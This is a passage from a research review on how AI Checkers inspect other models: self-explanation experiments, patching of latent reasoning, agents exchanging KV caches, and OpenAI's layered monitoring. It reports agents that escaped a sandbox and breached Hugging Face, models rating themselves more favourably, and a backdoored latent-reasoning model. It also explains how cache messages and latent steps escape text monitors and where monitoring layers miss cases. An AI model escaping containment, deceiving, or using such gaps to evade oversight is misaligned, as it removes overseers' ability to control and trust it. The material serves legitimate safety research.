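| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
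| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Hints | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The copy did better in all four comparisons, so a general difference in ability between Qwen and Llama can't explain the result. Without the training, the models got between 3% and 9% right when explaining themselves. Any privileged access they have is therefore of little use to a Checker that only asks them for an explanation.

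Much of the copy's lead seems to come from responding to the text as the Subject does, so the lead may not show insight into its own reasoning. In the hint test, the copy could ignore the hint, answer the question itself and report that answer, which would usually match the Subject's. Llama can't do this as well because it would often pick a different option. But anyone who can query the Subject can also delete the hint and ask again. In the patching test, when Li and colleagues withheld the patched activation from Qwen's copy, the copy still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with the activation.

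The feature test depends more directly on reading activations. The Subject was Llama-3.1-8B, and the test produced two scores, both out of 100. The first is another model's rating of how well each description matched a reference label. The second measures how well descriptions of whole activations predict where the activity appears.

| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the Subject's | Features | Whole activations |
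|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Subject | identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Accuracy on whole activations falls steadily as similarity falls. The 70B model did worse than the copy despite being almost nine times as large. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the Subject, did as well as the copy. When the Subject was Gemma-2-9B, the best explainer was a version that Google had trained to follow instructions, which scored 57.1 on features, against 43.5 for Gemma's own copy and 34.5 for Llama. Models closely related to the Subject explain it better, but a copy of the Subject has no special advantage over other closely related models.

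Some of this advantage comes from the format of the activations. The 70B model's activations are twice as long as the Subject's, so it needs an extra layer to translate the Subject's activations. When that layer started from random numbers, the 70B model scored 63.9 on features and 12.6 on whole activations. For the scores in the table, the researchers had first trained the layer to match the two models' activations. A different model can therefore learn some of the compatibility that a model more closely related to the Subject already has.

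### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the ordinary explanations that models give without special training. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a similar patient, perhaps one ten years older. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

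NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed a net 35.9% of the mistakes the predictor made without an explanation, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations.

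An outside model's explanation provided at least 88% of the benefit of self-explanation in every model family. The outside model had less information than in Binder's design, because it had no record of the Subject's other answers. With that record, its explanations might have helped as much as self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that some of self-explanation's advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning. The Gemma models don't write out their reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage, though it was still larger than chance would explain.

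Self-explanations improved predictions on average, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

### No advantage on everyday behaviour

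*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against privileged access. An AI investigator looked for surprising replies to real users' prompts, then edited each prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The paper turns each experiment into a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change the behaviour.

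The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about themselves and, separately, on questions about each other, with 23,944 examples in every training set. On well over a thousand new questions about each Subject, the model trained on itself did no better than the other model trained on it. Training helped, but only brought the models roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either Subject and saw only the conversation.

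Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus tools for reading a Subject's activations, including an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder. For Gemma-3-27B, Opus's AUC was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, so Opus still had to work out the cause, as it would from the text.

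Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a similar result without training the models. They measured how often nine models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a right answer under pressure or breaking a company's policy, and asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. When the models were given the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when each model's behaviour was predicted from other models' answers about *themselves*.

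Giving a model its own record didn't reveal any inside knowledge either. With that record, models predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record. The larger frontier models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering, as models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

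### Guessing the temperature

An older dispute concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Comsa and Shanahan reported in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a model could sometimes tell from a sentence it had just written whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as a modest form of introspection.

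Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too weak. By the same standard, a patient who wakes up and reads the thermometer a doctor used on them would be introspecting about their fever. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This requirement also rules out the shortcut in the hint test, where an outsider can just ask the question again.

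In one experiment, researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and none did better than random guessing.

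This is weak evidence about access to internals, because software applies the temperature outside the network, after the network has scored the possible tokens. A model could in principle notice that its text contains tokens it would have scored low, but one short sentence gives it few chances to do so.

### Why the results conflict

Two results don't fit the idea that models can explain their internals but can't predict their behaviour, though it would reconcile the feature results with the failures on everyday behaviour. Qwen's copy beat Llama by 25 points in Li and colleagues' hint test, which is about behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues found their small advantage in predictions of behaviour.

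A narrower claim fits the evidence better, namely that a copy may have an advantage when it can read activations in a familiar format or get the answer by doing the task itself. The questions about edited prompts meet neither condition. They supply no activations, and the answer depends on how often something happens across many long replies, which a model can't try out before it writes "Yes" or "No". But Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a hint test with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, even though a copy should have been able to answer the question itself. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may simply be fragile.

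They also suggest that a broad task needs more training data. Li and colleagues used about 12,600 examples of one kind of hint question, while the questions about edited prompts covered thousands of different behaviours. Both models might still have been learning how the Subject usually behaves, and the copy's advantage might appear only once they had learned this.

The learning curves from the feature test suggest the opposite. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama's copy had reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen had reached between 24% and 66% of its own. If that pattern is general, privileged access mainly helps a model learn quickly, and another model catches up once it has enough examples. Repeating the experiment on edited prompts with several amounts of data would help test this explanation. The copy's lead should shrink with more data if it is right, and grow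 if the earlier one is.

Another possibility is that the models behave too much alike for the experiments to reveal any private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' activations on a question to predict whether a Subject would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on the Subject's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that detected only whether Llama would answer correctly would also be right about Qwen most of the time.

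When the researchers looked only at questions where the two models differed, the Subject's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while any capable model can see that a maths problem is hard. The selection does favour the Subject's own probe, because any signal about the other model's success now points to the wrong answer. Yet such a signal would itself be private information, held by the other model, so the gap is still evidence that models carry some. (It doesn't show that they can report it, since a probe did the reading.)

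If Qwen and Llama react to most edits in the same way, this shared behaviour could also have hidden an advantage for self-explanation on edited prompts. The natural follow-up is to test only edits that affect one model and not the other, but Blandfort and Pawar's data give some reason to expect little from it. Their two tests of whether agents follow company policy had some of the largest differences between models, so self-knowledge could have helped a model predict its own behaviour. Yet self-predictions had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22 with behaviour, and other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour about as well. However, the models saw only the start of each task, which makes a long interaction hard to predict.

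Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour altered that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues nearly eliminated this drift by penalising changes in the model's ordinary replies, but its predictions got no better. Drift was therefore probably not what hid the copy's advantage in their experiment.

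### A close reader may be a poor judge

If closely related models are best at reading each other's activations, a Checker that reads a Subject's activations well may be less independent of it. Closely related models tend to share mistakes, and in the experiments on shared errors, models gained least from checking their own answers. Suppose a Subject wrongly treats two drugs as safe to take together. A near copy might accurately report this, then approve the answer because it makes the same mistake. An unrelated Checker might recognize the combination as dangerous but be unable to read the Subject's activations.

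A developer can have a copy of the Subject read the activations and an unrelated model judge what the copy reports. An outside agent can do this only if the Subject's weights are open. This division should help with mistaken beliefs, but the judge sees only what the copy reports, and the leaf oracle failed to report the word that its Subject was hiding.

So far the trade-off is an inference from separate experiments. No study described here measured both how well a set of Checkers could read a Subject and how many of the Subject's errors those same Checkers missed. The evidence linking similarity to accuracy comes mostly from one Subject with 8 billion weights and a handful of explainers, and the explainers most similar to the Subject all belong to the Llama family.

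Models with dissimilar activations can still make similar mistakes. Qwen's activations had almost nothing in common with Llama's, but that is partly because each network arranges its numbers arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. A developer that picks an unrelated Checker may therefore lose access and gain less independence than it expected.

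A Checker may not need to be closely related to a Subject to read it well. With its trained translation layer, the 70B model came within about two points of the copy on features, although it was still 16 points behind on whole activations. Better translation would have to close that gap too. Where outsiders already predict a Subject as well as it predicts itself, as they did on edited prompts, choosing an independent Checker doesn't reduce accuracy.

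A direct test would use Checkers ranging from near copies of one Subject to unrelated models, and measure how accurately each explains the Subject's activations and what share of the Subject's own errors it misses. The trade-off is real if the Checkers that explain the activations best also miss the most errors, even after allowing for general ability. The results would count against the trade-off if an unrelated model explained the activations as accurately as a near copy and caught more errors, or if near copies missed no more errors than unrelated models did.

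## Experiments that alter hidden reasoning and observe the effect

A Checker can read a Subject's activations perfectly and still not know which parts of them affect the answer. For example, a small network might work out the total cost of theatre tickets at £4 each. Halfway up, its activations hold the cost and the number of tickets, so for three tickets they are (12, 3). The layers above use only the cost, and the output is 12. A probe can still recover the number of tickets every time. The network used that number earlier to compute the cost, and it remains because each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them.

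Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a probe can find. Researchers run the model on one input, save an activation, and put it in the same place during a run on another input. Here they could repeat the five-ticket run with one entry taken from the three-ticket run:

- If they replace the cost, the activations become (12, 5) and the output changes from 20 to 12.
- If they replace the number of tickets, the activations become (20, 3) and the output stays at 20.

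Replacing the ticket number is the control. It shows that the output changed because of what the cost entry held, not just because someone interfered with the run.

In a real model, a patch often restores only part of the original behaviour. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure how much. They call the original run clean and the run on the other input corrupted, then copy a clean activation into the corrupted run:

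recovery = 1 − (distance from patched run to clean run) / (distance from corrupted run to clean run)

Distance here means how much the probabilities for the next tokens differ. If the corrupted run is at a distance of 2 from the clean run and the patch reduces that to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the distance.

Patching can understate or overstate the importance of the activations it replaces. If a model holds the same fact in several places, replacing one copy may change nothing. A patch can also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, and the output may then change for reasons that have little to do with how the model usually works.

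### Models that reason in activations

Latent reasoning models are the obvious place to use these tests, because they write no reasoning for a Checker to read. An ordinary model reads back only the token it picked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that choice passes on less than 16 bits, however much the last layer's activations held. A latent reasoning model skips the choice and uses those activations directly as its next input:

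input at step k + 1 = final activations at step k

After a fixed number of latent steps, usually six in the experiments below, a marker switches the model back to writing tokens and it gives its answer. (GPT-6 Astra, with its reported recurrent depth, still writes tokens.)

Most of the experiments use two designs, Coconut and CODI. Coconut's training starts with written solutions and replaces the written steps with latent ones, one stage at a time. CODI learns to solve problems both with and without written steps, and its training pushes the activations just before the answer to be similar in both modes. Researchers have mostly studied small versions, often built on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

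In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether latent reasoning models need their latent steps. They inserted the end marker early, after zero to five steps, and checked whether the answer changed. On two tests of logical reasoning, the answer almost never changed, even with no latent steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it on the same tests.

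This undercuts earlier researchers' popular explanation that the models do well because a hidden search follows many paths at once. On one of the logic tests, Coconut built on GPT-2 scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. But Coconut had also trained on worked solutions, which the other model never saw. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason through latent steps, the latent mode's advantage on logic was at most 0.3 percentage points, so the benefit had come from the training.

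On arithmetic word problems, however, the separately trained models needed at least some of their latent steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe used those problems to find out what the steps contained.

### Reading the steps back

The researchers applied the model's word-scoring step to each latent state and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took her. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's latent states, the top-scoring numbers included 30, then 40, then 70.

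A search program looked for such sequences in every problem. It found a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. It found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the ten tokens were not broad enough to match just any solution.

Those rates apply when the program can take a step's starting numbers from the question. When it also had to find them in the latent states, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models. These models' latent states mostly held the results of steps, not the numbers that went into them.

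A Checker usually won't have the expected solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the model's calculations without it. Their program takes the top number in a latent state and lists calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the latent state changes to match. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing Carmen's crosswords from 3 to 6 should change it to 60. The program tries three such changes for each step.

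For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when one of three changes had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. The rate for wrong answers was much lower, by up to 62 percentage points. Across the models, the program could usually verify a trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. The larger version of Coconut, with a billion weights, was harder to read, and its rate of verified traces fell by as much as 49 points.

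"Verified" here means only that the latent state tracks a calculation. The program showed this by changing the question and observing the state. It didn't test whether changing the state would change the answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model used the traces they found.

### A missing trace as a warning

If wrong answers usually lack a trace, a Checker could flag every answer without one for a closer look, even if the trace doesn't cause the answer.

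How well that works depends on how often the Subject is wrong. Suppose the program finds a trace for 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the Checker flags every answer without a trace. If a weak model gets 350 of 1,000 answers right, roughly Coconut's accuracy on these problems, the Checker flags 70 right answers and 455 wrong ones, so about 87% of its flags are correct. If a model gets 950 right, the Checker flags 190 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. In both cases it misses 30% of the errors.

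The alarm's reliability also depends on how the model was trained. Coconut and CODI were trained on human-style solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their own methods may fail on a model that developed latent reasoning some other way. Such a model could reason well in steps that match no words or numbers, and every answer would then set off the alarm. The tests also covered arithmetic with short, single-token numbers, so they don't show whether the methods would work on a plan to deceive someone, which has no running total to look for.

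Probes may work better in that case. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes Ramjee's work on a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor, where a probe on the latent states detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine.

### The same patterns without the mechanism

Aswal and colleagues are more sceptical that latent states can be read. In June 2026 they repeated two well-known readings of Coconut and CODI, this time with control models that lacked the supposed mechanism. Their most useful control keeps Coconut's training schedule but replaces the latent steps with a fixed set of learned placeholder tokens, so there is no feedback from one step to the next.

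The supposed evidence of a hidden search in Coconut is that probability gathers on the paths to the right answer over the latent steps. The placeholder model showed the same pattern without any feedback, and a version of Coconut with a shuffled training schedule showed the reverse pattern despite having the feedback. Similarly, intermediate results in arithmetic were readable more often in the placeholder model than in CODI, although CODI was far more accurate.

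The researchers then removed the latent steps, or the placeholders, and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Logic | Logic, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, shuffled schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

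The logic results agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. On arithmetic problems, Coconut depended heavily on its latent steps, while the version with the shuffled schedule did better without them. A Checker couldn't have predicted that from how readable the steps were.

Removing latent steps shows whether a model can solve a problem without them, which is different from whether it normally uses them. A model might use its latent steps when it has them and another method when it doesn't. Patching, which inserts latent states from a clean run into a corrupted one, helps to distinguish these cases. On the logic problems, the clean latent states restored none of the clean behaviour. On arithmetic, patching all the latent states together restored more of it than any other patch in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, even though the question stayed corrupted.

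Aswal and colleagues also found directions in the latent states that could flip answers on the logic problems when amplified. In Coconut and the placeholder model, these directions flipped answers more often than random ones did. They conclude that a model's use of its latent states is a matter of degree. However, they amplified the directions by up to a hundredfold, so the results are better evidence of what the states could do than of what they ordinarily do. The researchers acknowledge that interventions can push a model into unnatural conditions. Several explanations may also fit the results of the same intervention, as happened with the XOR networks.

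### Step by step, up to a point

A third group gave CODI a task where every intermediate value is known, and got the clearest example of readable information that does nothing. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used chains of multiplication in which each result wraps around at 50, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the model must compute

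3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which wraps around to 16

The intermediate value, 13, never appears in the input or the output, but the researchers could read such values from all six latent steps.

To find out which steps mattered, they changed the middle input. With 6 instead of 4, the intermediate value becomes 19 and the answer becomes 46. They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, a position at a time, and counted how often the clean answer returned:

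- At the marker that opens the latent steps, the patch restored the right answer in up to 100% of cases.
- At latent step 1 it restored about 80%, and at step 2 about 70% in the earlier layers.
- At the later latent steps it restored none.

As a control, they instead changed the last input, which the model doesn't need until the end. Patching the latent steps then restored nothing, but patching the answer position restored everything. So the latent steps carry the intermediate value, and the last input reaches the answer by a separate route.

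In another test, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading the latent steps and the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it read any one of the first four latent steps restored most of the accuracy. Steps 3 and 4 can therefore deliver the value even though patching them alone changed nothing, probably because the corrupted value was still available from the earlier steps. Steps 5 and 6 failed both tests, so a Checker that read 13 there would have found the right number in a place that had no measurable influence on the answer.

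On this task, CODI worked through chains of two or three multiplications in order. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, and giving the model as many as 20 latent steps didn't produce a longer chain of these values.

The arithmetic explains why this worked. When results wrap around at 50, many multiplications destroy information. Multiplying by 10, for instance, turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so later results don't depend on which one it was. About 59% of the possible multipliers lose information this way, so the answer to a long chain depends mostly on the last few inputs. When results wrap around at a prime number such as 41, no information is lost and every input matters. In that setting, CODI's accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value became unreadable.

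So a correct answer to a 31-step problem was not evidence that the network had taken 31 hidden steps. Early values can also be missing for the harmless reason that the task allowed a shortcut. These results come from a three-layer network solving artificial problems, and Liang and Pan leave open whether the results hold for other designs or for ordinary language.

### Removing a thought or swapping it

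Results from larger models are mixed. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which tested models of up to 8 billion weights. They reconstructed written reasoning steps from latent states quite closely, and small edits to an early state, chosen to favour a particular answer, changed between 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. But removing all the latent states changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the whole latent sequence from one problem into another changed 2.5%, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning.

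Chang and colleagues interpret the transplant as a successful transfer of a plan, because the probabilities moved towards the donor problem's answer more often than they did with written reasoning. This interpretation is generous, since the transplant left 97.5% of the answers unchanged. On these figures, written reasoning had far more control over the answer than latent reasoning did.

Removing latent states and swapping them between problems test different things, as *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) explains. A model may need something in the latent positions without needing anything specific to the problem, just as a fixed opening phrase can put a model in the right mode. Removing the states would then hurt accuracy, but swapping them would not. *CALR* (2026) reports both results in a model that reasons through compressed images of text, whose answers depended on having latent states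 even though states from different problems were interchangeable.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a stricter version of the swap. The researchers change one number in a question, take the latent thought that the model forms for the changed question, and insert it while the model works on the original question. If the model uses the content of the thought, it should give the answer to the changed question. This is a better test than a random swap because disruption alone is unlikely to produce that particular answer.

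Some recent models do seem to rely on their latent states. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes agents with 8 and 14 billion weights that mix written and latent reasoning. Their accuracy on competition mathematics dropped substantially when the researchers disrupted the content or order of the latent thoughts. Weak dependence on latent states may therefore be a feature of the early designs. One likely cause is that the model can still see the original question while it answers. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) argues that in models that process images, a latent state can be highly informative and still not matter, because the model can get the answer from the input instead.

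### Passing a cache instead of a message

Agents can also pass latent states to each other. Usually, the sending agent processes its material and passes on its KV cache, the stored keys and values for every token at every layer. The receiving agent places this cache before its own at each layer and continues "as if it had pre-filled the sender's context" (*Beyond tokens*, 2026). Both agents normally have to run the same model, because the cached keys and values would not be compatible with another model's layers. Passing the cache avoids the work of writing and reading a message, and avoids losing information by putting it into words.

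When agents send each other caches instead of text, a Checker that reads text sees none of the message, or only a label attached to it. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, built a system where several specialists each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator its full cache and a short written statement, and a Checker reads only the statements. With caches, the system got 33.8% of 65 difficult questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the agents exchanged text, though the researchers call that gain statistically weak. For 21 of the questions answered correctly, they removed the cache of a specialist whose evidence was essential, and 10 of the answers changed. The Checker couldn't have examined the caches that those 10 answers depended on.

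The cache may also hold information that no agent ever wrote down. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCGuard* that it encodes the sender's inputs and intermediate states, while most safety checks on groups of agents cover only text and tool use. They trained models to reconstruct private inputs from shared caches, and on one benchmark the attempts succeeded 87% of the time. That is bad for privacy but mildly encouraging for a Checker, because it means caches can be read. Their remedy is to transform the cache so that less can be reconstructed, which lowered the rate to 22%. This protects privacy but could also hide what a Checker is looking for.

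### Does the receiver use what the cache says?

Developers of these systems report higher accuracy and credit the "latent thoughts" that the agents exchange. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested that claim by swapping caches between tasks. The receiver gets one of these:

- the true cache, from its own task
- a mismatched cache, which the sender produced for a different task
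- a cache of the same size filled with zeros
- a cache of random numbers with the same average and spread as the true one

The mismatched cache is the important control because it is a normal cache that differs only in coming from another task. If the receiver does just as well with it, the receiver wasn't using what the sender had computed about this task.

Cheng and colleagues first needed a task that depended on what the sender passed on. The sender was given four made-up facts, each linking one random seven-letter string to another, and the receiver had to say which of four strings was linked to a given one. Without the sender's facts, the receiver could only guess. As a further control, they used a cache made from four similar facts that didn't contain the answer. The table shows results for LatentMAS, which passes on the whole cache, and two other systems. Each figure is based on 1,500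 answers, and answers that the scoring software couldn't read count as wrong.

| System | True cache | Mismatched cache | Facts without the answer | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (whole cache) | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm (11 of 36 layers) | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C (translated from another model) | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

LatentMAS clearly delivers content. With the mismatched cache, the receiver did worse than guessing because it used the other task's facts, giving the answer they implied about 64% of the time. KVComm delivered a little content. C2C, which uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model, delivered none that the test could detect. The audit covers one released configuration of each system, and C2C may still help on other kinds of task.

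The results changed when the receiver could solve the task alone. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on school mathematics, science questions and medical exam questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics was 93.7% with either the true or the mismatched cache. In science it was 96.6% with the true cache and 97.0% with the mismatched one, and in medicine 75.2% and 74.8%. In every test with Qwen3 models, they could rule out a difference larger than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had claimed. The smallest Qwen3 model showed a real advantage of 1.5 points for the true cache in mathematics. A model from another family showed no advantage, but its results were too noisy to rule one out.

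The medical questions show why the mismatched cache is necessary. Replacing the true cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal cache in front of its own, but which one made little difference, so the large drop with zeros isn't good evidence that the receiver was using the sender's work. *CALR* found the same pattern inside a single model. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a separate audit, also concludes that higher accuracy alone can't show that information passed from one agent to the other.

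To run this audit, a Checker has to capture caches, exchange them and run the receiver again, which in practice means controlling the machines. The result is an average over many tasks. It can show that a receiver tends to rely on the sender's content, but not what that content was on a given occasion or whether it was true.

LatentMAS's receiver could answer questions about facts it had received only as a cache, so a Checker with that much access might be able to load the cache into the same model and ask questions about it. Cheng and colleagues didn't try this. The Checker would need to treat the replies as cautiously as an activation oracle's.

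### Marks that show where a cache came from

Anyone who can alter a cache between two agents can change the receiver's answer without changing any visible text. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026), published in November, describes a defence. The sender uses a secret key to generate a pattern of pluses and minuses, then raises or lowers some of the cache's numbers by a tiny amount to match the pattern. A verification module with the key multiplies the numbers it receives by the same pattern and averages the results. In a simplified version where each change is 0.1, the changes contribute 0.1 to the average, while the original numbers mostly cancel out because they are unrelated to the pattern. If the average is too low, the cache came from somewhere else or changed on the way.

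The key also depends on the input, to stop anyone reusing an old marked cache for a new question. In the tests, the module detected the mark in all 1,500 handoffs with no false positives, and rejected 99.8% of reused caches. It could also identify altered layers. Accuracy on school mathematics was 92.4% with the mark and 92.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Brito and Baquero use a more conventional method, a signed record that includes a fingerprint of the cache. Their check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Unlike KVMARK's pattern, the signature is sent with the cache and doesn't change its numbers.

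If the keys are safe, both methods can show that a cache came from the expected agent and arrived intact, but nothing more. An agent that misread its evidence will still send a cache with a valid mark, and so will an agent that is trying to mislead the coordinator, because it has its own key. Both methods suit agents run by a single operator, who holds the master key in KVMARK, better than agents from companies that don't trust each other.

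## Evidence from systems in use and from expert interviews

A company that runs its own agents can mark the messages they exchange. It can also screen their activations, read their reasoning and stop them in the middle of a task. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described how it does this. It had expanded its monitoring after July, when agents in one of its tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

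### From probes to people

The system checks most activity cheaply and spends more computation on whatever looks suspicious. NDTV Profit and a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, describe four automated layers:

1. Probes screen the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
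3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the transcripts of the whole task and reconstructs the order of events. It can also run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcripts with outside evidence, such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a separate system that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

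OpenAI didn't design the layers around correctness, validity, faithfulness and provenance, but each can be matched to what it could establish:

| Layer | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Probes | Whether the activations resemble those seen in known misbehaviour, which answers none of the four questions |
| Reviewer model | Validity: whether the agent's stated reasons justify its actions |
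| Investigating agent | Correctness of the agent's claims about its work, and some evidence on faithfulness if its later actions contradict its stated aims |
| Comparison with logs | Whether the transcript is a true record of what the agent did, which is close to provenance |
| People | Any of these, for the few cases that reach them |

No layer tests faithfulness directly. A probe might flag an agent whose reasoning looks innocent, the case where reading activations should help most. But the flag then goes to a reviewer that reads text, and the reviewer may dismiss it because the text looks innocent.

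OpenAI also skips the probes for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag too much of this activity to save any work. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described classifiers that inspected activations at every token a model wrote. By late October, some of the work OpenAI watches most closely was going straight to Checkers that read text and actions.

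The random 5% guards against kinds of misbehaviour that the probes can't recognise. Like re-running random segments of an answer, it will probably expose a common problem eventually, but it can easily miss a rare one.

Adding layers of monitoring reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave seriously in 20. The probes flag 95% of the bad tasks and 5% of the others, so the reviewer gets 19 bad tasks and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the reviewer flags 90% of the bad tasks and 1% of the harmless ones, about 17 bad tasks and 500 harmless ones go to the investigator. If the investigator then flags 90% of the bad tasks and 2% of the harmless ones, people receive about 15 real cases and 10 false alarms. That is a manageable number to read, but the system has caught only 77% of the bad tasks, fewer than any single layer would catch alone.

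### Two incidents and no error rates

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's servers in the real incident.

OpenAI ran the replay after the incident, on a system it had strengthened because of that incident, so the replay is closer to checking a fix than to testing the system on something new. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also acknowledges that it wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the July test, so the escape isn't evidence that they failed.

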